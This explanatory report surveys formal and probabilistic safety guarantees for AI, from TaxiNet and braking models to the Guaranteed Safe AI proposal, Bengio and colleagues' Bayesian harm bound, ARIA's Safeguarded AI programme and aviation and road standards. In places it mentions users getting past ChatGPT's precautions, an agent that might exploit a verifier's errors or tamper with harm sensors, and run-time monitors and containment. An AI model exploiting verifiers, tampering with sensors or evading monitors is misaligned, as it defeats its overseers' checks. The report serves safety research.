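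A limit chosen this way is a percentile of past behaviour. Suppose engineers set b_max at a level that only one braking event in 1,000 exceeds. A car that follows others through 50 braking events a day will meet one harder than b_max about every 20 days. Most of these will end safely, because the car will usually be further back than the minimum distance or will brake harder than b_min. But the worst-case proof does not cover them, and the figure of one in 1,000 is a probability estimated from data.

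*SafeCast* (2025), a traffic forecasting method, replaces fixed limits with limits inferred from the recent movements of nearby vehicles. This is meant to make the limits more realistic and less conservative, but it would be risky in a safety proof. A driver who has braked gently for the past few seconds can still brake at 8 metres per second squared when a child runs into the road, and a following distance based on the gentle braking would then be too short.

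## Proposals to verify general-purpose AI against a world model

The designers of a self-driving car have to model the traffic around it. A general-purpose AI system might write software, balance a power grid or advise millions of people, so its environment model would have to cover a large part of society. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that developers build such models and use them to give powerful AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. They consider testing insufficient because testers can miss dangerous inputs that others later find. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release.

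### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three parts. The world model predicts how each of the AI's outputs will affect the world. The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier uses the world model to check the AI or its output against the specification, and produces a certificate that others can audit. In the probabilistic TaxiNet study, the models of motion and perception were the world model, Boeing's two limits were the specification, and PRISM was the verifier.

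Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | none; the assumptions are implicit in the training data |
| 1 | a trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | machine-learned causal models, tested against models that people made |
| 3 | causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | models proved to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
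| 5 | none; the specification must hold in every possible world |

The learned image generators described earlier would be at level 1. Engineers can mix levels within one system. They might model a sensor at level 5 by letting it report anything, as in the worst-case TaxiNet model, and use a weaker model for people.

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, since an accurate one would itself be a general AI. They suggest a non-deterministic world model instead, which gives a set of possible behaviours for each person, some of which may involve chance. The verifier has to check all of them. This is the same kind of imprecise model as the interval model for emergency braking.

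Suppose a storm hits a power grid with probability 0.02. The operator may respond in three ways, which lead to a blackout with probability 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. If nobody knows how often the operator chooses each response, the verifier uses the worst one and calculates a blackout probability of at most 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, distinguishes three grades of guarantee in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). A yes-or-no proof establishes that something never happens in the model, for instance that two subsystems never run at the same time. A sound bound establishes that the probability of an event is at most some number. The weakest grade is a calculation that would reach a correct bound if it ran long enough. Until then, its estimate may be too low, because it may not yet include every way the harm can occur.

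### Acting on the most pessimistic plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study how a verifier could bound the risk of a proposed action when several theories of the world fit the data. Each theory gives a probability for the data collected so far and a probability that the action causes harm. A theory's posterior is its prior (its weight before any data) multiplied by the probability it gives the data, then rescaled so that the posteriors of all the theories add up to 1.

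The table uses invented numbers for an AI that proposes new settings for a power grid.

| Theory | Prior | Probability of the data | Posterior | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.30 |

The average probability of harm, weighted by the posteriors, is 0.0086. A system with a limit of 1 per cent would therefore allow the action, although it is very dangerous if C is true. Bengio and colleagues instead take the highest probability of harm among the plausible theories. They rank the theories by posterior and keep theory i if

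P(i | data) ≥ α × (the total posterior of i and every theory ranked above it).

With α = 0.019, all three theories stay in the set and the bound is 0.30, so the system rejects the action. Raising α to 0.05 removes C from the set and lowers the bound to 0.01, so the system allows the action.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds this bound, for any action at any time. The result has four conditions:

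- The list of theories is countable and includes the true one.
- The true theory has a prior above zero.
- The verifier uses the exact posteriors and the exact probability of harm under each theory.
- α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory.

The data need not be independent. Misleading data can lower the true theory's posterior, but the chance that it ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. If it never falls that low, the true theory stays in the set, and the highest probability of harm given by any theory in the set is at least the true probability.

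Nobody knows which theory is true, so the engineers in the example have to allow for the smallest prior, 0.2. For 90 per cent confidence, α must be below 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, which keeps C in the set. If more data lowered C's posterior to 0.005, C would drop out at α = 0.019 and the engineers would keep their 90 per cent confidence. But if the true theory is a fourth one that nobody listed, the bound may be wrong however much data they collect.

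A long list of theories makes the bound very cautious. Bengio and colleagues tested it on a simulated agent that repeatedly chooses among ten actions with unknown rewards and dies if a reward exceeds a threshold. There were 1,024 theories with equal priors, so 95 per cent confidence required an α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, and the theorem gave no guarantee once α exceeded 1/1,024. With α close to zero, the system rejected almost every action, so the agent seldom died but earned little. With α close to 1, the agent died often, and the bound was usually too low for actions with a 50 per cent chance of harm.

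The bound also applies to one action at a time. If each of 25 actions carries a 10 per cent risk of death, the agent dies with probability 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 93 per cent.

Keeping several theories can protect the sensors that record harm. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts only when the sensors record it. As long as the sensors work, both fit the data equally well, so more data cannot distinguish them. With a small enough α, the system very probably keeps both. If the theory about real harm counts tampering with the sensors as harmful, the system can reject an action that would tamper with them.

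### Objections to any world model

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers proved that bugs in the Perseverance Mars lander's software would not cause the software to fail, but their proof did not cover the landing itself. By one analysis, software accounts for only about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

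Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about a model, but argues that the model need not be exact. For example, it can bound a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting its value. The same reasoning justifies a sound abstraction of a neural network. In both cases, someone still has to show that the bound holds for the real system.

Dalrymple and colleagues would include the model's possible errors in the calculation. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.001 per day, this lower bound is 69 per cent over a year. ε has to come from outside the model, and nobody has measured it for a model of society.

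They also point out that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They further argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans, accurate world models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because the AI only has to predict the results of the plan it chose, whereas a verifier's model has to cover every way harm could arise.

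Biology is Dickson's main example. Predicting exactly what a new virus would do to a person would require a simulation of the whole body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compared the biology needed for such proofs to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

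Ammann replies that a much simpler check could show that a virus cannot infect people. The verifier would compare every protein of the virus with every protein on the surface of human cells, and approve the virus only if no pair lets it enter. This check is conservative, because it would also reject some useful gene therapies. It avoids simulating the body but covers only one route to harm. It would not cover DNA inserted directly into human cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which Dickson also mentions.

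Like the aircraft's shadow in the TaxiNet tests, a route to harm that the modellers overlook is missing from worst-case and probabilistic models alike.

Both kinds also need a definition of harm. *Science of Safe AI* notes that formal verification often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, because such properties typically have no mathematical form. Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the proposal, argues in the comments on Dickson's post that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones whose safety is provable. Another commenter answers that this does not rule out harm to other systems. Programmers can specify what a program should do and prove that it does so even under attack, but to prove that it never triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database, they would need a model of all the software it might affect.

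Dickson adds that a correct proof does not show that the machine in front of us is the one the proof describes. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware.

Ammann would also use a run-time monitor, which switches to a backup controller when observations deviate from the model. One critic, in the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, calls monitoring an excellent idea but says a real guarantee would make it pointless. But the guarantee holds only if the model does, so it makes sense to monitor the model, as the TaxiNet monitor does for its assumption about perception. A monitor can detect only deviations that the sensors measure, and it may detect them too late.

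### Objections to one kind of model

Dickson argues that advocates expect proofs of a 0 per cent failure rate. This objection applies only to worst-case claims. Martínez Suñé replies that the proposal does not rely on a zero failure rate, because a specification can allow a small probability of harm.

A worst-case model of people may also be too broad to allow any action. If the grid operator in the earlier example can do anything, including switching off the grid, the bound on the blackout probability rises from 0.01 to 1, whatever the AI proposes. To lower the bound, somebody has to justify a claim about what operators will never do. Another comment on Ammann's reply asks how anyone could construct a sound over-approximation of human psychology. This matters because Ammann wants to use the method for AI systems that may be able to exploit it.

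Ammann proposes containing such systems and using them for well-understood tasks, such as managing power grids and supply chains. Ammann accepts that the method is unsuitable for chatbots, and for problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their behaviour averages out over a large group. Ammann thereby concedes much of Dickson's case, since Dickson's examples include chatbots that spread misinformation.

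A probabilistic model can treat sabotage as unlikely instead of having to rule it out. But it requires estimates of how often people behave in each way, and, as with traffic models, those estimates can go out of date when people react to the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues, in their criticism of testing, give the example of human drivers who become more aggressive once they are used to automated cars.

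The bound from Bengio and colleagues faces objections that apply to both probabilistic and worst-case abstractions. It holds only if the true theory is among those considered, and it can be so pessimistic that it blocks almost every action. It also requires posteriors that are too hard to compute exactly for realistic theories, so Bengio and colleagues expect to estimate them with neural networks. They list the resulting errors as an open problem because the agent that proposes actions might learn to exploit those errors.

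### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple launched the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, in 2024. Innovate UK's *Safeguarded AI*, a notice for the first funding call, describes the original aim as building a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents.

The programme has since moved away from that aim. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme cancelled the part that would have developed specialised AI for the work because general-purpose models were improving so quickly that they would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, Ammann reports that £18 million moved from this part to software tools, and that timely international agreement on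 a gatekeeper has become less likely.

As of December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes a £59 million programme with two parts: an open-source toolkit that lets AI agents produce verified models and software, and applications of these methods. ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. Eight projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware, with targets ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. Earlier projects on physical systems, including one that models pharmaceutical supply chains, continue to their planned end.

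These methods suit software better than society, because code describes exactly what the software should execute. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter. Dickson also expected code verification to remain useful. However, ARIA attributes its change of direction to the speed of AI progress, not to the objections about world models.

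The programme runs until the end of 2027, and its theoretical work still aims to develop a common language for deterministic, probabilistic and imprecise models. Ammann does not aim to certify autonomous systems in fields such as epidemiology and macroeconomics, and suggests that verifiers there may have to check models for consistency instead of correctness. An economic model could pass such a check and still make wrong forecasts.

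## How the claims relate, what data they need and what certifiers ask

Engineers often have one kind of safety claim and need another. For example, a regulator may limit the rate of catastrophic failures, while the engineers have a proof that covers a set of conditions. Engineers can turn such a proof into a failure probability, but not the reverse.

### From a set to a probability

Let B be the set of runs that a worst-case analysis covers, and F the set of runs that end in failure. The proof establishes that no run belongs to both. Any distribution P confined to B, meaning that P(B) = 1, therefore gives P(F) = 0, however it spreads its weight within B. If some real runs fall outside B, only those can fail, so

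P(F) ≤ 1 − P(B).

The conformal bounds for the car in the valley use this inequality with P(B) at least 0.95. The inequality also applies to a proof whose premise sometimes fails. If a landing proof assumes a camera error below 2 metres, and the error exceeds that limit in one of every 10,000 landings, the proof supports a failure probability of at most 0.0001 per landing.

A bound above zero on the failure probability P(F) does not establish worst-case safety, because it allows unlikely failing runs. Even P(F) = 0 may not rule out a failing run when conditions vary continuously. For example, if a network fails only when the sun is exactly 30 degrees above the horizon, a continuous distribution over sun heights gives that failure probability zero, even though it is possible. In a finite Markov chain, P(F) = 0 does mean that no path leads to failure, because every path has a positive probability.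 But this conclusion depends on which entries in the table of probabilities are exactly zero, and a finite set of images cannot establish that.

If we allow every distribution over the runs in B, the highest failure probability is 0 when B contains no failing run and 1 when it contains at least one, because one of the allowed distributions puts all its weight on that run. A worst-case claim therefore covers all distributions over B, a Markov chain gives a claim about one distribution, and interval models lie between them.

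| Claim | Example | What it quantifies over | What would void it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point probability | TaxiNet as a Markov chain | all runs together, weighted by one distribution | unrepresentative test images, or conditions that change |
| Interval with confidence | emergency braking | every distribution within the limits; the confidence refers to repeated collections of data | dependent frames, or more variation within a bin than the fitted curve allows |
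| Set with coverage | car in the valley | every behaviour inside the set; the coverage refers to new runs and new calibration data | new runs that are not exchangeable with the calibration runs |
| All behaviours in a set | safe following distance | every run in the set, one at a time | a behaviour outside the set, such as harder braking by the car in front |

All four claims also need a correct model of the machine's motion. Păsăreanu and colleagues say that relaxing the premises in the first row is challenging but important.

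Worst-case claims are easier to combine than probabilistic ones. If the perception error never exceeds 2 metres and the controller is safe for every error up to 2 metres, the system is safe. If each of two components meets its requirement with probability 0.999, the union bound guarantees only a 0.998 probability that both do, and this bound falls with each added component. Proofs about conventional software usually assume that inputs always meet some condition, which a neural network may occasionally break. *Science of Safe AI*, the report of the 2025 workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, therefore describes probabilistic guarantees as difficult to use in systems that mix AI with traditional software. The participants wanted AI systems to have both kinds of guarantee, but some worried that an exaggerated worst case could make a system overly cautious and so less safe. For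 example, a car that brakes hard for every hidden corner may be hit from behind.

### Three billion hours

Applying the 3/n rule to hours instead of images, a system must run for about three billion hours without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below one in a billion per hour. One machine running continuously would need about 340,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need about 1,000 years.

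A system that just meets the requirement would probably not pass. At a true rate of one failure per billion hours, it would fail three times on average in three billion hours, and would have a 5 per cent chance of not failing at all. A system with a tenth of that failure rate would pass about 74 per cent of the time. If one failure occurs, the total needed rises to about 4.7 billion hours.

Two papers from 1993 argue that engineers had no practical way around this problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is ten billion hours, so 10,000 copies running in parallel would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

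Developers normally fix the bugs they find, and reliability growth models use the resulting decline in the failure rate to predict the reliability of the corrected program. Butler and Finelli applied one such model to six programs from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. According to the model, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years of testing. For the other programs, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

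They found an exception for systems that act rarely and are quick to test. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. This exception doesn't apply to a camera network that processes ten images a second. Ashmore (2014) also argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and a developer who only follows the standard may miss an opportunity to reduce risk.

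In the other paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini examined testing, growth models, redundancy and good engineering practice, and showed how each reaches a limit as the requirement becomes stricter. Combining the evidence supports stronger claims, but these are still several orders of magnitude short of what some real applications require. Society can then accept the system with limited confidence, refuse it or relax the requirement. They regarded relaxing it as a political decision about acceptable risk.

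In a retrospective newsletter article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubts had shifted to the test equipment and the "oracle", the means of deciding whether each output is correct. For a perception network, the corresponding doubts are about the simulator's images and their labels. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the common belief that they had set a fixed limit, such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, on what anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

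Both papers are about conventional software, but the same testing arithmetic applies to neural networks. It also applies to a worst-case proof if the engineers rely on sampling to show that real runs stay inside B. They would again need three billion hours of failure-free testing to show, by testing alone, that runs leave B less than once in a billion hours.

### Redundancy and shared causes

Redundancy would greatly reduce the amount of testing needed if the redundant programs' errors were independent. Suppose three separately written programs vote on each output, and each is independently wrong with probability p = 10⁻⁶. At least two are wrong with probability of about 3p², or 3 × 10⁻¹². With one output per second, the system fails with a probability of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Engineers could support this value of p for each program with three million error-free outputs, which takes 35 days,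 instead of testing the whole system for hundreds of millions of hours.

Without independence, the chance of failure per hour could be anything from zero to about 0.5 per cent, which is 500,000 times the first figure. (Butler and Finelli give a looser upper limit of about 1 per cent.) For two components, the general formula is

Pr(both fail) = p₁p₂ + c,

where c is the covariance of the two failures, which is positive when they tend to occur together. The product p₁p₂ can be tiny even if each component is only moderately reliable, but c is a separate term. For the system to meet a target of 10⁻⁹, c must also be below about 10⁻⁹, and measuring such a small number takes as much testing as measuring the whole system.

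Suppose two sensors each fail once in 10,000 hours, and 1 per cent of these failures come from a shared cause, such as fog, that disables both. Both sensors then fail together about once in a million hours. If their failures were independent, they would coincide only once in 100 million hours. Making each sensor more reliable in clear weather would hardly change how often both fail together.

Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers wrote 27 versions of one program. On a million inputs, the versions failed with an average probability of 0.0007, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Networks trained on the same images could also share errors. Experiments like Knight and Leveson's can refute independence for unreliable programs but cannot confirm it for extremely reliable ones. If two versions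 failed together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would probably show no shared failure.

A backup can be more useful if it is simple enough to have no faults. Littlewood and Strigini point out that good practice and proofs are evidence for a "probability of perfection" and do not directly support any specific failure rate above zero. Suppose a perception system fails on one demand in 1,000, and engineers are 99 per cent sure that its monitor is free of faults. The pair can fail only if perception fails and the monitor is faulty. Whether the monitor has a fault does not change from one demand to the next, so the chance that the pair fails on a given demand is at most 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, provided doubts about the two numbers are unrelated. This holds even if a faulty monitor would miss exactly the cases in which perception fails.

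The 99 per cent figure still needs justification. For the TaxiNet monitor, a wrong motion model would count as a fault. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody collects data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false, so past experience offers little help.

### Prior evidence and safe operation

Another reply to the billion-hour problem is that engineers know a good deal about a system before they test it. But if they might be wrong, that doubt can matter more than the number they claim. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly an assessment made before operation can fail. In their slides, Bishop and colleagues consider engineers who are 90 per cent confident that the chance of a mishap is at most 10⁻⁶ per mission. If they know nothing about the remaining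 case, the chance could be as high as

0.9 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.1.

The 90 per cent here is a degree of belief, so it can be combined with a failure probability, unlike the confidence level of a statistical interval. The same calculation applies to a worst-case proof. If engineers are 99 per cent sure of the proof's premises, the chance of a mishap could still be 1 per cent.

Safe operation lowers this figure quickly, because a very dangerous system would probably have failed already. Even if the remaining 10 per cent of belief is distributed as unfavourably as possible, the chance of a mishap on the next mission is at most about 0.0004 after 100 safe missions and 0.00004 after 1,000, and it approaches the original 10⁻⁶ as safe missions accumulate. Without the prior evidence, 1,000 safe missions would only show that the mishap rate is below 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The calculation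 assumes all missions have the same risk, so a new airport or a retrained network would weaken the result. Doubt is greatest during the first missions, which is a reason to begin with few passengers or close supervision.

### Structured arguments and targeted tests

A structured argument divides a claim that is too strong to test into smaller claims that engineers can support separately. Suppose a proof covers all runs within certain conditions, the system leaves those conditions once in 10,000 hours, and a monitor misses one such departure in 100. The system can then fail at most about once in a million hours. Engineers can check the first rate with a feasible amount of driving or flying. To check the second, they need about 300 departures without a miss, which would take three million hours to occur naturally. They therefore have to create departures deliberately, in a simulator or on a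 test track, and show that these resemble real ones.

Strigini (2025) sees a benefit in writing such arguments out formally even when they fail. This can expose an outlandish claim and identify the missing evidence that might prove a more modest version.

Creating dangerous conditions on purpose can greatly reduce the number of test runs needed. Suppose strong glare occurs in one run in 10,000 and causes a failure in a tenth of those runs, so it contributes 0.00001 to the failure probability. Engineers who sample runs at random would see about one such failure in 100,000 runs. If they instead simulate 1,000 runs with glare, they will see about 100 failures, and can multiply the measured failure rate by the known frequency of glare to estimate its contribution.

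This measures only the risk from glare. If another 1,000 runs without glare produce no failures, the failure rate in ordinary conditions could still be 0.3 per cent, which is 300 times the contribution from glare. Targeted sampling can therefore support a very low total failure rate only if something else, such as a worst-case proof, covers the ordinary conditions. The engineers also have to identify glare as a hazard and know how often it occurs.

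*Science of Safe AI* describes falsification methods, which automatically search for rare scenarios that lead to critical violations. Because these searches favour dangerous cases, they do not estimate how often such cases occur. The workshop also found that there are still no adequate measures of how thoroughly a set of tests covers a neural network's requirements.

### What aviation authorities ask

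Aviation combines a numerical target with rules about how developers work. For large aeroplanes, European and American rules require any catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable", which the accompanying guidance interprets as an average probability of less than one in a billion per flight hour. The rules also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, whatever its probability.

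The target is based on the historical accident rate. Serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. That left an allowance of one serious accident in ten million flight hours for all systems together. The guidance assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them.

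The target applies to failure conditions of the aircraft, and the authorities do not ask developers to prove a failure rate for software. The standard DO-178C requires more rigorous development and checking for more critical software. Littlewood and Strigini had criticised this approach in its predecessor, arguing that regulators demanded a very low probability of failure and, because nobody could demonstrate it, accepted an insufficient method. Some defenders of the standard agreed that nobody could demonstrate it, but argued that a regulator therefore cannot reasonably require it. Scheduled air transport has been remarkably safe, as Strigini acknowledges. That record is evidence for the practices as a whole, but most of it comes from systems without neural networks.

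The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing separate requirements for AI. The second issue of its concept paper covers Level 1 systems, which assist people, and Level 2 systems, which work with them. One of its central ideas is learning assurance, which means evidence that developers have managed a model's data, training and testing with enough care. In June 2026 EASA released a proposed third issue for a ten-week consultation, adding reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems (advanced automation). EASA (2026) describes its approach as risk-based and covering the whole life cycle. Developers therefore have to argue from several kinds of evidence, and neither a failure probability for the network nor a worst-case proof would be enough alone.

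None of this was binding as of September 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025 and closed comments in March, but had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. The first proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2, according to *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* (Avionics and Testing Innovations). A perception network trained on labelled images, like TaxiNet, could fall within it if a pilot remained involved. An aircraft that taxied without human supervision would probably have to wait for rules on Level 3.

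Industry is writing a technical standard to accompany such rules. SAE International, an engineering association, and EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation equipment, set up a joint committee in 2019. Its main document is ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 at SAE. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) presented the draft as a "process standard", so it belongs with the rules on how to develop a system and does not set a failure rate. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) expected to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting material, including an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, is due by the end of June 2027.

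In its stated aims, the committee attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems. This is misleading for a network like TaxiNet, which always gives the same estimate for the same image because its parameters stay fixed after training. The uncertainty is in the images, so a certifier still has to ask for either a distribution of conditions or a set of them.

### What road-vehicle standards ask

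Road vehicles have no single equivalent of aviation's one-in-a-billion target. ISO 26262, the standard for faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems, sets targets for random hardware failures, such as fewer than one in 100 million hours for the most critical functions. For software, it instead prescribes development methods that get stricter as the level of risk rises.

A perception network can cause an accident without any fault in this sense, for instance by missing a pedestrian in unusual clothing. Under ISO 21448 (2022), which covers such shortcomings, developers must look for the conditions that trigger them, choose a criterion for acceptable remaining risk and show that the vehicle meets it. The criterion may be a rate of accidents or dangerous events, so the safety argument can include a probability where one is available, but the developer chooses the acceptable rate.

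UL 4600, which *Science of Safe AI* lists as the safety standard for autonomous driving, requires a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence. It does not prescribe a failure rate or a particular kind of proof. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) similarly requires an argument that a vehicle's AI components are safe enough for their purpose. An assessor could accept error probabilities for the perception network and a worst-case proof for the planner in the same safety case, if the developer shows how the two results combine.

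UN Regulation 157, as adopted in 2020 for cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane, includes a requirement for bounded behaviour. When a slower vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision if the time to collision is more than

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The other vehicle must also hold its speed and have been visibly moving sideways for at least 0.72 seconds. With a difference of 10 metres per second, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres. The requirement applies to every such manoeuvre, however rare, but it does not oblige the car to avoid a collision when another vehicle cuts in closer. IEEE 2846 likewise does not require a probability that its assumptions about other road users hold.
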